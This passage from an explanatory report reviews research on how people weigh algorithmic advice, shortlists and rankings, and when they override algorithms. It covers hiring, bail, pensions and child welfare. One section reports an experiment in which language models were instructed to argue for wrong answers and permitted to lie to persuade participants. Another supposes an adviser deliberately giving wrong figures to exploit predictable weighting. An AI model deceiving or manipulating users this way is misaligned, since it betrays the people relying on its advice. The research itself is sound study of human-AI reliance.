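|---|---|---|---|
| Two items, best first | 69.3% | 55.2% | 66.5% |
| Two items, shuffled | 69.3% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| One item | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |

Shuffling helps only if it stops the order from swaying her. If she still favours whatever is on top, shuffling makes matters worse, because x1 is then as likely to be second as first. She should at least know that the order is random. Fong and colleagues' results suggest that knowing this would remove the effect of trust but not the tendency to start at the top and stop early. Shuffling is therefore safer for two or three items, which most people will read in full, than for 20.

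Someone who does judge independently may lose nothing when the order is removed. In the three-item example with equal accuracy, she already achieves 69.3% with the unordered pair, and no way of combining the two complete rankings can beat that. If she and the algorithm prefer different items in the pair, their opinions are equally good evidence, so the algorithm's order gives her no reason to change her mind.

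Seeing the order helps her when the algorithm is more accurate than she is. In the earlier example of cases that are easy for the algorithm, taking the first item would raise her chance of finding x1 from 73.3% to 86.7%.

A company may also lose customers by shuffling its results. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports that the marketplace Thumbtack decided against fully random results, even for a subset of searches. The company expected fewer successful matches and feared that visibly poor results would damage its reputation. It randomised pairs of results instead.

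A smaller change is to hide the ranks by leaving out numbers, scores and labels such as "best match" while keeping the items in the same order. This may work for someone who uses the list once, but regular users will probably work out what the order means, as Fong and colleagues' participants did within ten rounds without any labels. Listing the items alphabetically or by date would prevent this, but it has the same drawback as shuffling for people who stop early.

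The most direct way to protect a person's independence is to have her judge the options before she sees the list. A doctor could write down her own ranking of the likely diagnoses and then use it to choose from the algorithm's shortlist. If she sticks to that ranking, w is zero. This takes time and is impractical for an employer with a thousand applications, but she could rate the shortlisted applicants in shuffled order and see the algorithm's order only afterwards. She could still use that order if she has reason to think the algorithm is more accurate than she is.

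Judging first also makes it easier to hold on to a wrong answer. That may be one reason the doctors in the orthopaedic study still did worse than the language model alone. They all judged first, so we can't tell whether seeing the suggestions first would have helped.

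## When do people follow algorithmic advice, and when do they discount it?

People usually move part of the way towards algorithmic advice. If they haven't seen the algorithm make mistakes, they often give its advice more weight than the same advice from other people. They tend to discount it when they are confident in their own judgement or the question is one of personal taste. Even people who favour algorithmic advice often give it less weight than its accuracy justifies.

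### Three measures of reliance

Weight on advice is how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between them:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight on advice is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. In the earlier hiring example, the manager put applicant A at 66 and the algorithm put A at 80. If she revises her estimate to 75, her weight on advice is 9/14, or 0.64.

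When people choose between options instead of giving numbers, researchers can count how often a person who first disagrees with the algorithm switches to its choice. The manager first prefers applicant B, while the algorithm prefers A. After giving both of the algorithm's estimates a weight of 0.64, she still puts B slightly ahead, so she does not switch.

Researchers can also ask whether people want to use the algorithm at all. Suppose the manager has to decide in advance whether her bonus will depend on her own estimates or on the algorithm's. The algorithm's errors are typically smaller than hers, so she should choose the algorithm.

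This manager therefore looks moderately reliant, stubborn or fully reliant depending on the measure, although her behavior is the same in each case. Her behavior is also sensible, because 0.64 is the best weight if the errors are independent.

Very different behaviour can also produce the same average weight. The average is 0.5 if everyone moves halfway towards the advice, and also if half the people adopt it and the other half ignore it. A person's weight is undefined if her first estimate already equals the advice, although learning that the algorithm agrees may make her more confident.

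All three measures leave out the effort of getting the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play a city manager who forecasts quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. In some rounds, participants could see the advice of a "personal AI" only by typing a code of four to ten characters within eight or ten seconds. Some never tried, and others tried and failed. When two AI recommendations appeared automatically, participants combined both with their own first forecast, to which they gave about a third of the weight. A low rate of use can therefore mean that people distrust the advice or that they never got it.

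### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known evidence that people avoid algorithms comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. In one task, participants estimated where a US state ranked by its number of departing airline passengers. Some had seen the past performance of the algorithm, the human, or both, and the researchers compared them with participants who had seen neither.

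Participants in *Algorithm Aversion* chose whether to tie their pay to the future forecasts of an algorithm or a human. Those who had seen the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Anyone who expected the algorithm to be nearly perfect could reasonably lose some confidence in it, but choosing the forecaster who has just done worse is hard to justify.

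Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported what looked like the opposite in *Algorithm appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and made a final estimate. Everyone doing the same task got the same advice, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true in a sense, because the "algorithm" was an average of other people's estimates.

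| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predict songs' places in the charts | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predict how much a stranger would like a possible date | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Guess a person's weight (university sample) | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In the first of these experiments, people's confidence in their estimates also rose more after advice from the algorithm (nine percentage points) than after advice from other people (four points). When 52 others in the university sample could pick their adviser, 75% picked the algorithm over another participant. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the dating experiment, and on average they wrongly expected people to give the algorithm's advice 0.14 less weight than advice from other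 people.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues mainly studied how people respond after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues studied advice from an algorithm whose record participants had not seen. In Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, participants who had seen no past performance either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent.

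The papers also differ in what people compared the algorithm with. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task from 2015, without showing them any record of performance. 88% tied their bonus to the algorithm when the alternative was another participant's estimate, compared with 66% when it was their own. So part of what looks like distrust of algorithms is people's attachment to their own judgement, which also makes them discount advice from other people. Both percentages may be inflated, because participants read that "thoughtful analysts" had built a sophisticated model.

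### What later studies found

Later experiments do not show a general preference for advice from either people or algorithms. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021) reports no real difference in initial adoption of investment advice, at 56% of participants for a human expert and 57.7% for an algorithm. By the seventh day, adoption was 16 percentage points higher for the algorithm. The participants came from an online work platform and, as the paper notes, may be unusually comfortable with technology.

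In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the mixed results with a meta-analysis (of 163 studies, according to MIT's *How we really judge AI*). They argue that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. If either condition is not met, people prefer humans, by about half a standard deviation on average. A person may therefore trust software to detect fraud but want a human to conduct her job interview.

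The size of the preference also depends on how researchers measure it. In the same meta-analysis, AI did better when studies asked about attitudes than when they observed behaviour, so asking people whether they like algorithmic advice is a poor substitute for observing how they use it. AI also did better when each participant saw only one kind of adviser. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) argue in *Not all AI is created equal* that consumers' resistance to AI is changing quickly and is often an artefact of research methods. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes another meta-analysis, which separates bystanders who judge advice from people who have to decide whether to follow it.

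### Seen mistakes and stated accuracy

The effect of seeing mistakes probably depends on how clearly people can tell that the algorithm was wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw forecasts next to the actual results. Logg and colleagues cite an older experiment by Dijkstra in which people kept preferring an "expert system" even after it had been wrong.

Outside the laboratory, people often have to judge advice without ever learning the right answer. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, studied this situation with 377 people, who each looked at 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants first gave the probability that the person was over 21. They then received advice from an AI assistant, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. They received no feedback between rounds. Participants showed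 little sign of giving a recommendation less weight when the previous one must have seemed wrong to them.

Half the participants also read that the assistant was right about 76% of the time, better than most people, and each message they saw repeated its success rates for people over and under 21. This made no meaningful difference to how far they moved. When asked afterwards how often the assistant had been right, they said 68% on average, and the other participants said 67%. The information may have had little effect because participants who didn't receive it had already guessed roughly the right figure, and a more surprising figure might have had more effect.

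The 60,252 pairs of answers are far from what Bayes' rule predicts. When the assistant says "More likely Over 21", the odds that the person is over 21 should rise by a factor of 2.8, because its stated success rates imply that it says this for 83% of people over 21 and 30% of people under 21.

| First belief that the person is over 21 | After the advice, by Bayes' rule | After the advice, average participant |
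|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 7% | 32% |
| About 45% | 69% | 53% |

People changed their beliefs most when they had been almost certain that the opposite of the assistant's answer was true, and much less when they had been unsure. If they already leaned clearly towards the assistant's answer, their beliefs hardly changed, although agreement from a fairly accurate source should have made them surer. Kovach and colleagues found that two simple models predicted the average changes better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule. In both models, people move a fixed share of the way towards a belief that fits the recommendation.

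People who were nearly certain may still be wise to revise their beliefs a lot. The calculation with Bayes' rule uses their first beliefs as stated, but first judgements in this task were right only 62% of the time, so a person who said 2.5% was probably overconfident.

These revisions also show that measuring reliance by how often people switch answers can give different results from measuring it by how far they revise. On average, the move from 45% to 53% changes the answer, but the larger move from 2.5% to 32% does not. A researcher who counted only switches would conclude that the unsure participants had responded more strongly.

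*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites research in which people's preference for algorithmic advice weakened as the algorithm's past performance became more transparent. It also cites evidence that the words used to describe the human and the algorithm affect how competent each seems, which may explain some of the contradictory results.

### Confidence and expertise

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (2022) cites research finding that people's confidence in their own decision largely determines whether they accept advice. This is consistent with the airline task, where participants rated the algorithm as more accurate than themselves and themselves as more accurate than other participants. Although some of them were presumably wrong about being better than others, that belief is enough to explain why fewer participants chose the algorithm when the alternative was their own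 estimate than when it was another participant's.

Experts may discount advice whether it comes from an algorithm or from people. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups guessed a person's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events, including Britain formally beginning to leave the European Union by July 2017. The online participants relied more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from people, as in the other experiments. The professionals relied little on either source, even when guessing the person's weight, where they had no special knowledge.

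It is hard to attribute this to expertise alone, because the professionals were also older and almost all men. Discounting the advice was not always a mistake. The advice gave only a 12% chance that Western governments would impose sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016, and they did so two days before the year ended.

A newer experiment on pensions shows a similar link with confidence. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. Each participant then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their allocation. Participants' bonuses depended on how their final portfolios performed in a simulation.

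With eleven products, a person can change her portfolio without moving towards the advice. Choi and colleagues therefore count only the part of each change that points towards the recommendation. Suppose someone starts with everything in product 1, the AI recommends splitting the money equally between products 1 and 2, and she ends up with 80%, 10% and 10% in products 1, 2 and 3. If Δ is her change and g is the change the AI recommended, her weight on advice is

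(Δ · g) / (g · g) = (20 × 50 + 10 × 50) / (50² + 50²) = 0.3.

The rest of her change, which includes the move into product 3, has nothing to do with the advice.

In the experiment, 81% of participants revised their portfolios. The average weight on advice was 0.51 among those who revised, and 0.41 when participants who changed nothing are counted as zero. But some participants might have moved in the same direction if they had simply reconsidered without any advice. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. The difference between their final portfolios was 37% of the difference between the two recommendations.

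Some participants also saw a short explanation of the recommended portfolio. The figure was 41% for them and 32% for the rest. That gap could easily be due to chance, though the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from the explanation.

Overconfident participants followed the advice less. About their original portfolio, 27% of participants believed that it offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3%. Those who mistakenly believed this moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. Choi and colleagues asked about these beliefs after participants made their final choice, so some may have exaggerated their portfolios' merits to justify keeping them.

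### Personal taste and the adviser's reasons

People seem to resist algorithms more when the question has no objectively right answer. Allu and Kagan cite research by Castelo and colleagues in which consumers trusted algorithms for tasks with a verifiable answer but resisted them for matters of taste. In other studies, people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes.

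The dating and music experiments, in which participants gave the algorithm more weight, don't necessarily contradict this, because the participants were predicting other people's tastes. A song's place in the charts is a fact that anyone can look up, and someone predicting whether Julia will like a man's sense of humour knows that the answer depends on Julia's taste, not their own. But someone choosing a film for themselves has good reason to think they know their taste better than an algorithm does.

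With personal dilemmas, people may care about an adviser's reasons as well as its conclusion. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers answered each one. For a participant who put caring for others above achievement, they would reply as follows:

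| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason | Chosen as the one to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares her decision and her reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Shares only her decision | Go to the party | Showing up strengthens your reputation | 29% |
| Shares only her reasons | Stay at home | Caring for a friend also means not wearing yourself out | 40% |

The most popular adviser argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. Park and colleagues suggest that people may appreciate an alternative when the argument for it starts from what they care about.

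I find the evidence for this weak. Of the two advisers who recommended the favoured decision, people did not clearly prefer the one whose reasons matched their own. No adviser disagreed with both the decision and the reasons, so people may have just wanted to hear the other side. The researchers also inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire instead of asking. Some participants may have wanted to stay at home all along, in which case the "opposing" adviser agreed with them.

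When participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, the adviser who shared only their reasons lost its lead, and no other adviser clearly replaced it. The share of people who wanted no adviser at all rose from 12% when the AI would only give advice to 27% when it would draft a message for them to check and 38% when it would act for them. People with strong values were especially likely to refuse advice and drafts. These were hypothetical choices about whom to use, and nobody had to follow the advice, so they reflect willingness to delegate more than how much weight people give to advice.

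### Control over the result

People are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts if they can modify them, even slightly. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, across three studies in which participants chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's and were paid according to accuracy.

*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes research in which giving people control over an algorithm's process or output reduced their aversion to it, but giving them control over its inputs did not. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists other remedies researchers have tried, such as letting people choose the training algorithm or explaining that the system considers individual characteristics.

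Such remedies typically have a small benefit. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combines 89 effects from 32 experiments and finds an average effect of 0.23. Even so, a firm that currently ignores algorithms may gain a lot by getting people to use one. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 firms in which many did not use algorithms for forecasting and those that did made smaller errors. The survey can't show that the algorithms caused the smaller errors, since better-run firms may be more likely to adopt them.

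### Behaviour and the optimal weights

People can prefer algorithmic advice to human advice and still give it far too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues told people exactly where the advice came from. The human advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's was based on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the human advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34.

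Someone with no reason to think herself a better judge than a random stranger should give that stranger's estimate a weight of 0.5. If the algorithm averages the estimates of 314 such strangers, she is one of 315 equally good judges, so she should give it a weight of 314/315, or nearly 1. This holds even if all the judges share some errors, because her own estimate shares them too. By this standard, participants underweighted the human by about 0.26 and the algorithm by about 0.66. They gave the algorithm only about 0.1 more weight than the human, when they should have given it about 0.5 more.

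Someone who underweights an algorithm's advice may still be more accurate than the algorithm, depending on how correlated their errors are. If the hiring manager gives the algorithm a weight of 0.34 instead of 0.64 and their errors are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of her error is 5.7 instead of 4.8, which is still better than her own 8.0 and the algorithm's 6.0. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same weight gives a standard deviation of 6.5, and she would do better to copy the algorithm.

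Specialists make both mistakes too. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the correlation between the two. Ignoring the correlation is the double counting that Amin and colleagues analyse. When the algorithm is more accurate than the person, both mistakes lead her to overweight her own opinion.

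There is no clear optimal weight for the pension portfolios, so a weight of 0.41 is neither too high nor too low in itself. The aggressive portfolio offered a higher return for more risk, and the right balance depends on the investor. Following one recommendation instead of the other changed how much risk people took, but made no detectable difference to their return per unit of risk.

### The same weight in every case

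People can give an algorithm's advice the right weight on average but still give it too much in some cases and too little in others. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong use the term "naïve advice weighting" for when people give the advice a constant weight, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. According to Choi and colleagues' summary of the published evidence, the weight responds only weakly to how informative each forecast is.

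In the hiring example, suppose the manager has worked with half of the applicants before. Her errors have a standard deviation of 3 for those applicants and 12 for the others. The algorithm's errors have a standard deviation of 6 for all applicants, and the errors are independent.

| | Best weight on the algorithm | Error with the best weight | Error with a constant weight of 0.5 | Better of the two alone |
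|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants she knows | 0.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 3.0 (manager) |
| Applicants she does not know | 0.8 | 5.4 | 6.7 | 6.0 (algorithm) |

With the constant weight, she follows the algorithm too much for the applicants she knows and too little for the others. In both groups, she does worse than the better judge alone. But her average weight of 0.5 equals the average of the two best weights, so a researcher who looked only at averages would find nothing wrong.

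People who always give advice the same weight are also predictable, and an adviser could exploit that. Suppose the right forecast is 100, the personal AI will say 120, and people give equal weight to both advisers and none to their own first forecast. An adviser who says 80 will bring them to exactly 100. Liu and Sinchaisri tried this rule in their forecasting game. It reduced people's average error but did not remove it, as expected, because participants also gave weight to their own first forecasts. A firm that did this would be giving advice it knew to be wrong, and users who found out might reasonably stop trusting it.

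### From single answers to ranked lists

Most of these experiments offered people one number or one answer, so they leave open how people use a ranked list. Weight on advice measures how far someone moves towards a recommended number, and a list doesn't supply one. Researchers could instead count how often people switch to the algorithm's first item, but this is crude. A switch counts the same whether the person had ranked that item second or ninth, even though someone who had ranked it ninth has changed her mind much more.

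A person choosing from a shortlist can seem to follow the algorithm's order even if she ignores it. In the running example, where the shortlist shows two of three items, her favourite of the three differs from the algorithm's first item 49% of the time. In 22% of those cases, she chooses the algorithm's first item because her favourite is not on the list. A researcher who counted these cases as switches would wrongly conclude that she relies substantially on the algorithm's order.

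The weights on advice from these experiments also can't be used as the anchoring weight w in the earlier model. Moving 34% of the way towards a good estimate usually improves a person's own estimate, but in the anchoring model, a w of 0.34 would be enough to make a two-item shortlist worse than the algorithm alone. Measuring w would require people to rank the same items with and without seeing the algorithm's order.

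It is also unclear what people would count as a mistake in a list. If the right diagnosis is second out of five, a doctor may think the algorithm failed, or think it succeeded because it included the answer. If doctors lose trust only when the right answer is missing, longer lists should help preserve their trust, but none of these experiments tested that.

Most of the experiments that measured how much weight people give to advice asked for a first judgement before showing the advice, while people searching for a film or a flight usually see the list first. In a chat, their requests also shape the list. Allu and Kagan found that people without a menu often asked for kinds of event that were not in the catalogue, or searched too narrowly. Someone who then takes the first suggestion is relying partly on the algorithm and partly on her own guess about what was available.

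## Do people follow the algorithm in the right cases?

People follow an algorithm somewhat more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The difference usually makes them more accurate than they would be alone, but it is too small for them to beat an algorithm that is clearly better than they are.

### What switching gains and loses

Suppose a person picks an answer, sees the algorithm's answer, and then either keeps her own or switches. If both answers are right, she ends up right. If both are wrong, she ends up wrong, even if she swaps one wrong answer for another. Her decision matters only when exactly one of the two is right, so

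final accuracy = person's accuracy + s1 · P(only the algorithm is right) − s2 · P(only the person is right).

Here s1 is how often she switches when only the algorithm is right, and s2 is how often she switches when only she is right. Selective reliance means s1 is higher than s2.

In the running example, the person and the algorithm are each right 66.5% of the time and make independent mistakes. Only the algorithm is right in 0.335 × 0.665 = 22.3% of cases, and only the person is right in another 22.3%. If she switches equally often in both, her gains and losses cancel out, whether she switches always, never or half the time. If she switches in 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, her accuracy rises to

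66.5% + 0.6 × 22.3% − 0.4 × 22.3% = 71.0%.

With perfect selection, it would reach 88.8%. To match the 69.3% from the two-item shortlist, she needs a gap of about 13 percentage points between s1 and s2.

Complementarity requires two conditions:

- she does better than she would alone if s1 · P(only the algorithm is right) > s2 · P(only the person is right);
- she does better than the algorithm alone if (1 − s2) · P(only the person is right) > (1 − s1) · P(only the algorithm is right).

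The second condition compares the algorithm's mistakes that she avoids with the correct answers she rejects. The better the algorithm is, the fewer mistakes she can avoid and the more she loses on average each time she rejects its answer.

### Telling good advice from bad

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often people switch to an AI's answer, using ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements. The tasks all had two possible answers and included diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. In 21% of cases only the AI was right, and people switched to its answer in 34% of those. In 13% of cases only the person was right, and people switched to the AI's wrong answer in 20% of those.

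By the accounting rule, these rates raise people's accuracy by 0.34 × 21 − 0.20 × 13 = 4.5 points over what they achieve on their own. Copying the AI every time would have raised it by 21 − 13 = 8 points.

People could fall short because they can't tell good advice from bad or because they are too reluctant to switch. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, which uses these measures:

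- discrimination, d′ = z(s1) − z(s2);
- bias, c = −[z(s1) + z(s2)] / 2.

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means a person can't tell good advice from bad, and a positive c means she is reluctant to switch. The average rates above give a d′ of 0.43 and a c of 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to switch.

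If people had only become less reluctant to accept the AI's corrections, they would have done just slightly better than the AI. With their ability to tell good corrections from bad ones fixed at a d′ of 0.43, the best they could do is accept about 91% of the good corrections and 82% of the bad ones. That would gain them 8.5 points, half a point more than copying the AI every time. These figures average over very different tasks, and in some of the datasets people with advice did beat the AI.

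An adviser's track record can help people decide whether to trust it, but not necessarily which of its answers to trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, and then discuss five of them with an adviser, usually a language model, that had been told which answer to argue for. In one experiment, the model argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some participants, and for the wrong answer in all four with the others. In the fifth, it always argued against an answer that the participant had got right. Participants were, on average, 95% sure of these answers.

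| Share who gave up their right answer | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Participants got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people learned to distrust a bad adviser, but those whose adviser had a perfect record gave up a correct answer two times in three. A good record seems to make people switch more often in general, which helps if the adviser is usually right but doesn't make them better at catching its mistakes. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference.

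Jones and colleagues tested whether people respond to the truth of a claim by pooling the first and last conversations from all four experiments. In these conversations, whether the model was right did not depend on its record. People switched to the model's answer 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The gap depended on how sure people had been of their own answer, on a scale from 0 to 100%. The last column below applies each pair of rates to the running example.

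| | Switch when only the AI is right | Switch when only the person is right | Gain in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten datasets of AI advice | 34% | 20% | 3.1 points |
| Conversations, average | 81% | 71% | 2.2 points |
| Conversations, person 50% sure | 83% | 82% | 0.2 points |
| Conversations, person 90% sure | 77% | 60% | 3.8 points |

These gains are about as large as the 2.8 points from the two-item shortlist, which doesn't require the person to judge when to trust the algorithm. But the conversations may understate people's abilities, because the researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie. People may find it easier to notice an ordinary assistant's mistakes.

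### When the algorithm is better than the person

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people alone were more accurate than the AI alone, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the algorithm. Reluctance to switch could produce much of the same pattern even if everyone were equally good at judging when to trust it. The table below applies the switching rates of 34% and 20% to a person who is right 66.5% of the time, assuming independent mistakes.

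| Algorithm alone | Together | Compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.5% | −1.0 points |
| 60% | 68.0% | +1.5 points |
| 66.5% | 69.6% | +3.1 points |
| 75% | 71.7% | −3.3 points |
| 90% | 75.4% | −14.6 points |

The person gains from every algorithm here except the weakest, but she wastes most of what the best one offers.

Newer AI has not removed the shortfall. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall loss among its studies from 2022–23, a possible sign of progress. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI and found much the same pattern as before, with people using AI doing 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

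Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis* could show that shortfall, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the newest models.

Conversation can produce better results than the accounting rule allows. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed answers from 667 people to questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, while two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, were right 71% and 39% of the time alone. People did better with either model than alone, and people with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone.

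Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o turned a wrong answer into a right one on 29% of tasks and a right answer into a wrong one on 8.6%. With the weaker model, the figures were 25% and 12.3%. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they were not just copying its answers. Discussion can lead to an answer that neither side had at the start, whereas the accounting rule assumes that two wrong answers stay wrong.

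Riedl and Weidmann found no such benefit when they applied their method to older experiments in which 1,621 people received advice with explanations but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who received advice were less accurate than people who didn't. People achieved 21% to 38% of the gain possible with perfect selection. In Berger and colleagues' data, the equivalent figure is 4.5 out of 21 points, or about 22%. The two analyses share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

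### Overrides at work

In the experiments, most participants had little at stake and no special knowledge. Managers and judges often have information about a case that isn't in the algorithm's inputs, which should make their overrides more valuable.

This advantage was not enough for the hiring managers in *Discretion in Hiring*, by Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015). Fifteen firms introduced a test that rated applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone. The test was useful, since people hired after its introduction stayed in the job about 25% longer.

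Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while an applicant with a better rating went unhired. They calculated each manager's exception rate by dividing the number of exceptions by the most the manager could have made with the same applicants and number of jobs. The average rate was 22%. Managers whose rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, or about a week less for a typical stay of 99 days. Their hires were no more productive per hour in the more limited data on output, so these managers were not obviously giving up longer stays to get better workers.

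Bail judges vary more than this average suggests. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and the paper gives suggestive evidence that they made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to striking events.

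A more encouraging example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare screeners use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. For more than a year, a computer fault caused the system to miscalculate some of the information behind the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the scores the screeners saw.

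Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The tool marked the riskiest cases for mandatory investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to reject one. They investigated 66% of all marked cases, but only 57% of those marked by mistake. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high among cases without the mark.

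The screeners had heard the calls and could look up the families' records themselves, so they often had the correct information. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived. It is probably easier to spot a score that doesn't fit the records than a wrong prediction based on correct records. De-Arteaga and colleagues' results therefore show that people can catch faulty inputs, but not that they can predict a child's future better than a working algorithm.

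### Outcomes that nobody sees

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer in every case, so they can calculate both switching rates. At work, people often learn only what happened to the option they chose. A firm finds out how long the person it hired stayed, but not how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, and a court doesn't find out whether a defendant it detained would have come back for trial.

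It can be impossible to tell a good override from a bad one when outcomes are known only for the defendants who were released. Suppose an algorithm recommends detaining 100 defendants and a judge releases 20 of them anyway. Four of the 20 (20%) miss their court date. If 40% of all 100 would have missed theirs if released, the judge chose well, but if only 20% would have, the judge could have done as well by choosing at random. The overall rate could be anywhere from 4% to 84%, because anywhere from none to all of the 80 detained defendants might have missed their date. The algorithm's own forecast may not settle the matter either, if it was trained only on defendants whom earlier judges released.

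The child-welfare data suggest that the screeners chose well which cases to investigate. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Here too, though, nobody knows how many of the families the screeners turned away also needed help.

Hoffman and colleagues partly filled the gap by looking at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who were hired there in a later month. Those with green ratings stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and those with yellow ratings stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants also seemed to stay longer than the yellow ones hired ahead of them, but that difference was only 4% and could be due to chance.

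The data also didn't include job offers. If a green applicant turned down an offer and the manager then hired a yellow one, the manager would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. The main result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened.

Angelova and colleagues developed methods for bail decisions, where outcomes are only partly visible. In general, it helps if cases are assigned to judges at random, because lenient judges then release some people whom strict judges would have detained, and researchers can see how those people behave.

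Top-item recovery is even harder to check in a setting like hiring. If the new employee does well, the firm still can't know she was the best applicant unless it also learns how the others would have done.

### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score can make a person selective even if she can't tell which individual answers are wrong. In the earlier example of cases that are easy or hard for the algorithm, suppose she always switches in the easy cases and never in the hard ones. She then switches 63% of the time when only the algorithm is right and 21% of the time when only she is right. Her accuracy is 76.6%, the same as when the algorithm decides the easy cases.

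Real people seem to make less use of this information. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing the AI's confidence. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher described radiologists who became more accurate when the AI was confident but less accurate when it was uncertain. On average, the AI made no difference to their accuracy, although it was more accurate than most of them. They would presumably have done better if the AI had given no prediction when it was uncertain.

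The evidence on explanations is mixed. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect, while in the 2026 one, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. That result is exploratory, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. People can also improve by following a good AI more often whether its advice is right or wrong, so improvement alone doesn't show that they rely on it selectively. Across 16 sets of results with explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear improvement in how well people told right advice from wrong.

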